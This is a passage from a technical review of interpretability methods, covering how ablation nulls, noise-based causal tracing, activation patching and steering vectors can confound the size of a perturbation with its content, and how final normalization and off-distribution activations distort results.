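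Resample ablation, which here replaces a block's output with its output on another image, gives a further check on size because it displaces the output about √2 times as far as mean ablation does. In MambaVision-T, it did 0.18 points more damage than mean ablation on average, or about 1.5 times as much, and it was not significantly milder for any block. We would expect this if the damage depends mainly on the displacement's size and location.

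The conclusion depends on the outcome measure. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes. The log-probability of the correct class differed significantly between ablations and nulls for almost every block, by up to about 0.1. Kousar and Zia attribute these differences to changes in confidence, because the rank of the correct class hardly differed between the two.

### What shuffling and sign flips break

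Each null has a weakness when one channel is much larger than the others. Suppose a residual stream has four channels with typical sizes of 70, 10, 10 and 10, and an ablation changes each by a tenth of its typical size.

| Perturbation | Values | Length | Change relative to typical size | Cosine with real Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ablation | (7, 1, −1, 1) | 7.2 | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1 |
| Shuffled | (1, 7, 1, −1) | 7.2 | 1.4%, 70%, 10%, 10% | 0.23 |
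| Signs flipped in channels 2 and 4 | (7, −1, −1, −1) | 7.2 | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.92 |
| Signs flipped in channels 1 and 2 | (−7, −1, −1, 1) | 7.2 | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | −0.92 |

Shuffling has moved the large value into a quiet channel, which now changes by 70% of its typical size. The shuffled null matches the ablation's length but could do far more damage, even if the content of the ablation matters. This may have happened in DeiT-Small's first layer, and a sign-flip null there would help check.

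Sign flips keep large values in their original channels but leave about half the channels exactly as in the real ablation. When no channel dominates, the unchanged and reversed channels roughly cancel in the cosine, so the null is nearly orthogonal to Δ. However, the unchanged channels still do any damage they would do on their own, which makes C too small. In the example, one channel dominates and every choice of signs gives a cosine above 0.88 or below −0.88, so the null tests little more than the ablation and its reverse.

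Mean ablation often avoids the problem because subtracting the mean removes constant outliers. In four attention blocks of MambaVision-T, the largest channel of the output was 5 to 9 times the median channel, but the largest channel of Δ was only about twice the median. In five other blocks, a few channels dominated Δ, and in four of those blocks the shuffled null was harsher than the sign-flip null. Zero ablation would leave the constant outliers in Δ, so shuffling is a less suitable control for it.

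The two nulls agreed closely in MambaVision-T, with an average C of −0.016 for shuffling and −0.005 for sign flips. But neither controls for the model being more sensitive to some directions than to others. A shuffled Δ, like an isotropic random direction, may point mostly along directions in which activations vary little and the model responds weakly. Kousar and Zia acknowledge that C would count this difference in sensitivity as content.

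### Removing several blocks at once

Ablating one block at a time can miss content that several blocks share. Kousar and Zia removed all six Mamba blocks from MambaVision-T together, and then all six attention blocks. The figures show the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Blocks | Sum of separate ablations | Ablated together | Null, separate permutations | Null, shared permutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
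| Six Mamba blocks | 1.06 | 3.90 | 1.27 | 1.80 |
| Six attention blocks | 2.96 | 20.58 | 4.22 | 7.81 |

The separate permutations shuffle each block independently, which destroys any alignment between the blocks' perturbations. This makes the control too weak, because aligned perturbations add up. Six perturbations of length 1 have a combined length of 6 if they all point the same way, but only √6 ≈ 2.4 if their directions are unrelated. The shared permutations shuffle all blocks in a stage the same way, which preserves the alignment. This control does more damage than the separate permutations, but still much less than the real ablation. The larger versions of MambaVision gave similar results.

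For pairs of blocks, the alignment accounted for most of the excess damage. Of the four pairs of attention blocks with the largest excess, only one reduced the model's accuracy significantly more under real ablation than under an aligned null.

The group results are strong evidence that these blocks do something that perturbations of equal size do not disrupt. But the null adds noise to blocks that still work, while ablation stops them from responding to their input. Under the null, later blocks in the group can still compensate for damage to earlier ones. This may explain much of the difference, and it fits Kousar and Zia's view that blocks of the same type compensate for each other. The perturbations also match the ablations in size only where they enter the stream. After the last block, the real ablations had moved the stream by 0.37 and 0.47 of its norm, compared with 0.25 and 0.29 for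 the aligned nulls.

### Controls in language models

Many controls for ablation in language models match the number of parts removed. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) zeroed the weights that compute attention keys in the first thirteen layers of Gemma-3-1B-IT. The average response length fell from 27.4 to 2.9, but zeroing the same number of weights at random left it at 27.3. Without any keys, an attention head can't distinguish between tokens, while scattered zeros may change its output only slightly. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the role of the keys from the size of the disruption.

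A count-matched control can also do more damage than the ablation. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed layers of one type from Qwen3.5-0.8B and compared this with removing the same number of layers at random. The random removals did more damage on average, partly because some included critical early layers.

#### Sets of SAE latents with the same norm

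Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, match the length of the displacement. They ask whether a model uses the same SAE latents when it answers a question immediately as when it writes out its reasoning first. They delete the latents active in both cases from the model's activation when it answers immediately, and measure how much the probability of that answer falls.

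The control deletes a set of latents that are active only for the immediate answer. Latents are added to this set in random order until their combined vector is about as long as that of the shared latents. The table shows results averaged over layers for LogiQA, a set of logical reasoning questions.

| Model | Fall in probability, shared latents | Fall in probability, control | Number of shared latents | Latents available to the control |
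|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.642 | 0.141 | 61.0 | 39.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.356 | 0.052 | 56.7 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.145 | 0.065 | 13.4 | 4.2 |

Wang and colleagues describe the control's effect as close to zero, but in Llama-3.1-8B it is 45% of the shared latents' effect. Across all their models and datasets, the control's effect ranges from 0.017 to 0.173.

The control may also be too small. In Llama-3.1-8B, it has only about four latents to match the length of thirteen. If all latents were equally strong and nearly orthogonal, four would reach about 56% of the target length, and the latents available in Qwen3-8B would reach 80%.

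The shortfall would be larger if the shared latents are stronger than the rest, and one result suggests they are. Deleting an equal number of the strongest latents, shared or not, had almost the same effect as deleting the shared ones, with a fall of 0.678 in Qwen3-8B. Reporting the lengths the control reached would show how much of the gap comes from size.

Two sets of latents can differ even when their combined vectors have exactly the same length. One vector may lie mostly along the activation and the other mostly at right angles to it, so deleting them would rotate the activation by different amounts. The sets may also contain different numbers of latents, or their vectors may point in directions along which activations vary by different amounts.

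#### Neurons matched by layer and activation

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) matches individual neurons by activation size. Zhou selected 256 MLP neurons that respond to frightening scenes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that also accepts images. Zeroing them lowered the model's recognition rate for frightening scenes by 12.9 percentage points. For the control, Zhou instead zeroed a substitute for each neuron, chosen from the same layer with a mean absolute activation within 10% of the original's, or the closest available. Over 20 such draws, the recognition rate changed by less than half a percentage point on average.

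Zeroing two neurons with the same activation can move the residual stream by different distances, because each neuron adds its activation times its own fixed output vector. If both activations are 2 and the output vectors have lengths 0.5 and 2, zeroing the first neuron moves the stream by 1 and zeroing the second moves it by 4. The displacement from zeroing a set of neurons also depends on how closely their contributions align. If 256 neurons each contribute a vector of length 1, the total length is about 16 when the vectors point in unrelated directions, but 256 when they all point in the same direction.

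Averaging over images creates another mismatch. Suppose a neuron activates at 2.5 on frightening scenes and 0.5 on each of the three other kinds of scene in the experiment. Its mean is 1, so a neuron with a constant activation of 1 would count as a match. On frightening scenes, where Zhou measured the main effect, zeroing the selected neuron removes 2.5 times as much activation as zeroing its match. Measuring the length of the whole set's output on the test images would address all three problems.

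The large gap between the selected and matched neurons makes it unlikely that the number of neurons or their layers explains the result, but it is weaker evidence against an effect of size.

### Damage hidden by the final normalization

Removing a component can change the norm of the final residual stream, and the last normalization step then rescales all the logits. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that this rescaling hides some of the damage from ablation. They were studying self-repair, in which the correct token's logit falls by less than the removed component contributed. Researchers usually attribute self-repair to later components compensating for the loss.

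They call the component's contribution to the correct logit its direct effect, DE, and calculate it with the normalization scale fixed. Let S be the scale by which the model divides the stream in the original run, and S′ the scale after ablation. If no later block responds to the ablation, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in DE

Suppose the original logit is 10 and a head contributes 0.5 of it, which ablation removes.

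| S/S′ | Change from rescaling the original logit | Change from losing the head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1.02 | +0.20 | −0.51 | −0.31 |
| 1.06 | +0.60 | −0.53 | +0.07 |
| 0.98 | −0.20 | −0.49 | −0.69 |

A 2% change in scale hides almost 40% of the head's contribution, and a 6% change makes the ablation look beneficial. If the ablation lengthens the stream instead, the damage looks too large. Ablating even a head with no direct effect would then lower the logit by 0.20.

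A small displacement is enough to change the stream's norm by 2%. If the stream has norm 100 and the head's output has a component of length 2 along it, removing the head shortens the stream by about 2%. Rushing and Nanda suggest that such alignment is common because components that predict the same token write in similar directions.

Rushing and Nanda tested one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalization scale fell on 100% of these tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. In this model, no attention or MLP block reads a last-layer head's output, so any apparent repair must come from normalization. For another last-layer head, zero ablation raised the correct logit on some tokens where the head had been helping. Across their experiments, they estimate that normalization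 may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

This kind of self-repair follows from the geometry of normalization and doesn't require any component to change its behaviour. If a head's output lies exactly along the stream, removing it changes only the stream's length, and the final normalization cancels that change completely. This part of the output counts toward the direct effect only because the calculation holds S fixed.

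A shuffled null doesn't reproduce the shortening, because the shuffled vector is usually almost at right angles to the stream and leaves its norm nearly unchanged. When the outcome is a logit or a log-probability, the null can therefore look more damaging than the real ablation of a useful component. Fixing the final scale at its original value in both runs prevents this. The change in scale doesn't affect accuracy or the rank of the correct answer, because multiplying all the logits by the same factor doesn't change their order.

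Normalization inside the network also complicates ablation. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses an attention head and the MLP block in the same layer. The MLP block receives a normalized stream that includes the head's output, so removing the head also changes what the MLP block writes. Khemais derives a first-order formula for this interaction. In small transformers trained on a synthetic task, a theory that ignored the interaction predicted the effect of ablation less accurately when the interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations.

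Khemais also shows that ablation can understate a component's importance even when no other component changes to compensate. If several components carry the same information, removing one may leave the decision unchanged because the others are enough. In other cases, components do compensate, and Khemais cites experiments on nine models in which ablation activated dormant backup components and distorted estimates of importance. In either case, removing the components together, as Kousar and Zia did with groups of blocks, can reveal a shared role.

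## Patching: noise level, natural differences and off-distribution states

Patching changes an activation by the difference between its values in two runs, so the experimenter sets the size of a patch indirectly, by choosing how the runs differ. One option is to add noise to the prompt. Another is to write a second prompt that differs in a single respect.

### Noise on the subject's embeddings

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses a method called causal tracing to find where GPT models recall facts. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then runs it again with Gaussian noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Eiffel Tower". The noise in each coordinate has three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. A third run keeps the noise but restores one activation from the clean run.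 If the probability of "Paris" recovers, the restored activation probably carries information about the fact.

Noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings is a large perturbation. If the coordinates of an embedding average zero and have standard deviation σ, the embedding has a length of about σ√d and the noise a length of about 3σ√d, so their ratio ρ is about 3. Because the noise is nearly at right angles to the embedding, adding it turns the embedding by about 72 degrees. Swapping in the embedding of an unrelated token would move it by only √2 times its length, less than half as far.

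Meng and colleagues also tested other kinds of noise. Uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ is 58% as long as the Gaussian noise. Noise with the mean and covariance of real token embeddings is roughly as long as an embedding, or a third as long as the Gaussian noise. Both had smaller effects than the Gaussian noise, but the effects were still large enough for causal tracing. The effectiveness of the covariance-matched noise at that length fits the finding in GPT-2 small that covariance-matched directions disrupt the model more than isotropic ones.

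Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the method is highly sensitive to the noise level. They write that the model can still recover the correct answer with slightly less noise than the standard amount. A restored activation then has little to repair. A plateau would produce this kind of sensitivity, since a small reduction in noise could move the output back across a steep rise. The result for uniform noise suggests that the critical noise level differs between models or prompts.

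### Where noise and token replacement disagree

Zhang and Nanda compared the standard noise with replacing the key tokens by similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, in a window of several adjacent layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. With replaced tokens, the peak was between a fifth and a half as high across window sizes.

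Noise doesn't always exaggerate peaks, however. In GPT-J, token replacement gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did for addition and subtraction. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

Token replacement and noise also identify different attention heads. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. With logit difference as the metric, token replacement identified five important heads and noise identified eight, with only three in common. Earlier studies using other methods had also found four of the five heads from token replacement.

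Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never reaches on real text. Their evidence comes from the name-completion task, where they corrupted the repeated name. One first-layer head normally helps by linking the repeated name to its first occurrence. With noise, its attention pattern largely disappeared, and the head appeared to harm performance on two of the three outcome measures.

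They also examined the heads that copy a name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name 58% of their attention. With noise, they gave 26% to the correct name and 21% to the other name. A normally working head might well attend to both names in this case, because once noise hides the repeated name, the prompt no longer shows which name is the answer. The split therefore doesn't show that the heads have stopped working properly.

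Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhang and Nanda restored the clean outputs of the heads that determine which name the copying heads avoid. On a scale where 1 is the clean run, this brought the logit difference back to 1.04 when the input had been corrupted by replacing tokens, but only to 0.49 when it had been corrupted with noise. The noise must therefore also have disrupted something other than these heads' outputs.

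The two methods disagree partly because they remove different information. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" in "Angela Merkel is the leader of". Patching then finds components that distinguish the two people, but not components that recognize a political leader, because both prompts contain one. Noise removes both the person's identity and the information that they are a political leader. Scaling the noise to the distance between the original and replacement embeddings would show how much of the disagreement comes from the size of the perturbation.

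### Noise levels in later work

Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement, with noise only where no suitable replacement exists. Heimersheim and Nanda noted in 2024 that noise had not been used much recently, but three papers from 2026 still use it, all with the factor of three. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) adds noise in models that route each token to a few of many MLP blocks. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) estimates σ separately for each model from the embeddings of its subject tokens. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models judge sources, averages results over ten draws of noise.

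Estimating σ for each model keeps the relative size of the noise similar, at around 3, but models may differ in how much noise they tolerate. Averaging over draws keeps the results from depending on a single draw, but doesn't show whether another noise level would give different results.

Sometimes no noise level is suitable. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. Corrupting the input by substituting or rearranging real data moved the output away from the background class, but Gaussian noise made the network strongly confident in that class at every level tried, from 0.05 to 2 standard deviations. This reversed the sign of the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs. Recovery scores divide by that difference, so the scores from Gaussian noise were not comparable with those from the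 other corruptions.

An experimenter can instead choose the noise level from a dose-response curve. *NoisyCoconut* (2026), which adds noise to hidden states to produce varied lines of reasoning, first measured accuracy over a wide range of noise-to-activation ratios. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, then fell steeply and levelled off near chance. It then used a ratio of 0.2, where accuracy was within 2–5% of normal. Causal tracing needs a higher ratio, just large enough for the model to lose the answer.

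### When a patch has a natural size

Suppose an experimenter copies the whole residual stream at one layer and position from one prompt's run into the same place in a matched prompt's run. The model produced the copied activation, so its norm and direction are ones that occur there naturally. The displacement is the distance between the two prompts' activations at that site, so the experimenter has no coefficient to choose.

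This natural size can be tiny. In a GPT-style model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so matched prompts have identical activations up to the first token that differs. At later positions where the tokens are the same, the difference starts at zero and appears only as attention brings in information about the change. Patching the final token at an early layer may do nothing because the two activations are still almost identical. Reporting the distance ‖x′ − x‖ alongside the effect would reveal this.

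A patch loses its natural size if the donor activation comes from somewhere else:

- **Another layer.** At 4.5% growth per layer, an activation from layer 24 of GPT-2 XL is about 1.7 times too long for layer 12. Rescaling it corrects the length but not the direction.
- **Another position.** In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's norm can be 310 times that of an ordinary token.
- **Another model.** Norms can differ up to twentyfold, and the coordinates of separately trained models don't correspond.

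Position mismatches can arise even between answers to the same prompt. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a library for interpreting reward models, which score text according to human preferences. It patches activations position by position between a preferred and a less preferred answer, up to the length of the shorter one. Once the answers diverge, the same position might hold a full stop in one and a name in the other.

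Partial patches cause a different problem, because combining pieces of two runs can produce a point outside the region where real activations lie. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc. Suppose the disc has radius 1 and is centred at the origin, with the target activation at (0, 1) and the donor at (1, 0). Replacing only the target's first coordinate gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. This patch moves the target by 1, while a full patch would move it by 1.41. So a patch can be smaller than the natural difference and still land where no real activation lies. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustive patching of coordinates eventually produces points outside the original shape, unless that shape is a box aligned with the axes.

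Patching the whole residual stream at only one position is still partial in a broader sense, because the other positions keep their activations from the prompt being patched.

### Steering vectors at natural size

A steering vector may be much longer or shorter than the natural differences at the same site. Shih, Winnicki and Darve measured both in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They used function vectors, which average the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. A correct prompt contained ten examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. The shuffled version paired the same words wrongly. The researchers added the vector at the final token of shuffled prompts and tested whether this restored the correct answer.

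The reference patch replaced the final token's activation with its value from the correct prompt, after the steered block and after every later block. With this patch, both models chose the correct answer on all 64 test prompts. The effects below are fractions of the patch's gain in the correct answer's log-probability relative to an alternative.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
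|---|---|---|
| Median natural difference | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Length of steering vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Ratio of the two | 77 | 26 |
| Effect of steering at full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Effect of steering at natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Effect of patching one block | 0.014 | −0.015 |

Shih and colleagues conclude that steering can succeed without recreating the activation the model would naturally have at that layer. Their results support this in the two settings tested, but don't show a threshold. If the effect were proportional to length, steering at natural length would have an effect of 0.544/77 ≈ 0.007 in Qwen, exactly as measured. In Llama it would be 0.032, which lies within the 95% interval of −0.002 to 0.035.

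The natural differences are also small for reasons unrelated to steering. The correct and shuffled prompts contain the same words and end with the same query. Shih and colleagues built the vectors from heads in later layers but added them after block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama, where the natural activations can't yet contain those heads' outputs. Measuring the natural difference at the layers where these heads write might give much smaller ratios than 77 and 26.

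Another experiment fits the idea that later layers use the added vector directly. Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual block and subtracted it at a later block. In all 14 cases, this eliminated the task-specific effect unless they waited until late in the network to subtract it (blocks 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama). The earlier layers had not converted the vector into a lasting representation of the task.

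Shih and colleagues used separate prompts to find a layer and coefficient with a strong steering effect, then tested only that setting for one task in each model. They selected a coefficient of 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama. Because they chose these settings for their strong effect, the experiment shows how strong steering can work but doesn't measure how often effective steering is this large.

#### Controls of the same length

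To test whether the content of these long vectors mattered, Shih and colleagues scaled other directions to the same length.

| Direction | Effect in Qwen | Effect in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Natural difference for the same prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural difference from other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Steering vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
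| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Llama, only the task's own vector had a large positive effect, whereas in Qwen every structured direction worked about equally well, even the vector for a different task. Comparing Qwen's steering vector with only the random direction would have made it seem specific to its task.

The random result is a weak baseline in both models because it comes from a single direction. The interval for Llama, −0.501 to −0.174, covers variation between prompts but not between random directions. Another random direction could have had a positive effect.

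#### A natural-sized edit that works

Shih and colleagues changed what a model computed next by making a natural-sized edit at a single token. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then took the average difference between activations for two states that differ in one bit, kept its components along 16 directions, and added the result at the token for the current state. The text stayed the same, but the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. In the first version, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, with a change 2.19 times as long as this edit.

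Edits in 16 random directions worked only about 2% of the time. This control uses the same number of directions as the edits it is compared with, but its edits may differ in length. Projecting a vector onto 16 random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space typically leaves only about 7% of its length, so a control built that way would be far too small.

A stronger control kept the edit the same but changed the next move. The predicted state changed with the move. A vector that only favoured one answer would not explain this. This result doesn't depend on the random control.

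### Harmless and harmful departures

An activation is off-distribution if it lies outside the range the model produces on real inputs. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods create such activations: adding the mean difference between two classes, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains a linear map to find a subspace that seems to hold one variable, then swaps only that part of the activation between two runs. For each method, the altered activations differed from the natural ones more than two samples of natural activations differed from each other.

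Such a departure can be harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 leaves the result the same, however long v is. More generally, a departure is harmless for a claim about the output if it doesn't change any later computation that affects the output.

A departure can be harmful if it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs. In one of their examples, activations have four coordinates. Class A consists of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One hidden unit computes

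max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

and outputs zero for all four. The mean of A minus the mean of B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the hidden unit outputs 0.5. The network now answers "A", but only because of a unit that no real A activation ever switches on.

The added vector has a length of 0.87, while the closest A and B activations are 1 apart. An intervention can therefore be smaller than the distance between natural activations and still activate a hidden pathway.

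An off-distribution change can also have no visible effect in the tested context but alter the output in another. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant change and recommend testing an intervention in several contexts, although no experiment can cover them all.

Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. The pathway may not matter to an experimenter who wants to show that a vector can control the model, but it does matter for a claim that the model normally uses that vector.

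Grant and colleagues reduced departures from the natural distribution in DAS by adding a training penalty that pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. In a Llama-based model, a small penalty did this without lowering accuracy. But an activation closer to the natural ones can still use a hidden pathway, and the paper gives no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

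### Screening patches by Mahalanobis distance

Nadaf automated this distinction in *reward-lens*. For each component, the tool estimates the mean and covariance of activations on clean data, and flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the mean exceeds 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if the patch changes the reward difference between the two answers by less than 10%, and harmful otherwise.

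The threshold of 2 would make sense for a single coordinate, but these activations have 4,096 coordinates. With an accurately estimated covariance, the squared distance of a real activation averages 4,096, so its distance is typically about 64. The check would flag nearly every real activation, and "harmful" would then mean only that a patch has a sizeable effect. A better threshold would be a high percentile of the distances of real activations not used to estimate the covariance.

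Another weakness of the labels is that effect size can't show whether a patch worked through the model's normal mechanism, since a patch that restores an important component should have a large effect.

A few dominant dimensions can make the distance misleading even with a suitable threshold. Dividing by the standard deviation in each direction stops coordinates from dominating just because they are large, but attention sinks can inflate that standard deviation. In the earlier example of a coordinate that is 300 at sinks, the sinks raised its standard deviation from 1 to about 30. A patch that shifts this coordinate by 30 at an ordinary token then counts as one standard deviation, although the shift is 30 times the normal spread for such tokens. The screen is therefore least sensitive to shifts in the coordinates where a patch could make an ordinary token resemble a sink. Excluding sinks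 from the covariance estimate avoids this.

#### A test with planted pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested several distance measures on models in which they had planted hidden pathways. The pathways were in later MLP layers and never activated on the unaltered test prompts. The tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she". The interventions included full patches, mean differences multiplied by up to 5, and DAS. If an intervention produced the intended answer, they switched off the planted pathway and checked whether the answer flipped, which would mean the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

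The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a genuine one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each range covers both tasks. The first two columns cover all types of pathway, and the last covers only pathways that push individual neurons outside their usual range.

| Model | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest real activation | Clamping later neurons |
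|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.60–0.82 | 0.35–0.47 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.44–0.69 | 0.25–0.53 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.40–0.61 | 0.35–0.62 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.28–0.50 | 0.20–0.32 | 0.89–0.96 |

Mahalanobis distance was moderately useful in GPT-2 small but usually ranked interventions in the wrong order in Qwen2.5-7B. A single coordinate holds 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, but this may not explain the wrong ordering. If the coordinate only made the distance uninformative, the values would be near 0.5, not 0.3. Distance to the nearest real activation, which doesn't use a covariance matrix, also did worst in this model.

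Liu and Chen suggest a more general reason. A small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. Distance then mainly measures how large a change the experimenter had to make. Recomputing the Mahalanobis distances without the dominant coordinate would show whether that coordinate made the results worse.

#### Checking what later layers do

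The test behind the last column examines later layers instead of the patched activation. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts with the same answer. They then repeated the intervention, forced every neuron to stay within its range, and measured how much of the margin for the chosen answer disappeared. A harmless departure scores zero because it changes nothing downstream.

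The test is well suited to the pathways in that column because each one pushes at least one neuron outside its range. Liu and Chen also planted pathways that spread over 128 neurons and kept each neuron within its range, so that only the combination was unnatural. The AUROC for these pathways was between 0.39 and 0.70, except on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where it was 0.94. Moving the later activations towards nearby natural ones before clamping helped in some models, but not reliably.

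In the original models, without planted pathways, no successful full patch depended on out-of-range neurons for more than a typical natural margin, and at most 0.8% of successes with mean differences and ordinary DAS did. These results are reassuring about out-of-range neurons but give little evidence about unnatural combinations. With planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when they didn't.

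Liu and Chen found one exception in Qwen2.5-7B, when they prevented DAS from using its original direction and the top one or four principal directions. On subject–verb agreement, about 30% of the successes depended on out-of-range neurons. These interventions also produced activations 2.5 to 7 times as far from nearby natural activations as full patches at the same site did. The interventions may have succeeded through the wrong mechanism, but Liu and Chen can't confirm this because there is no planted pathway to switch off.
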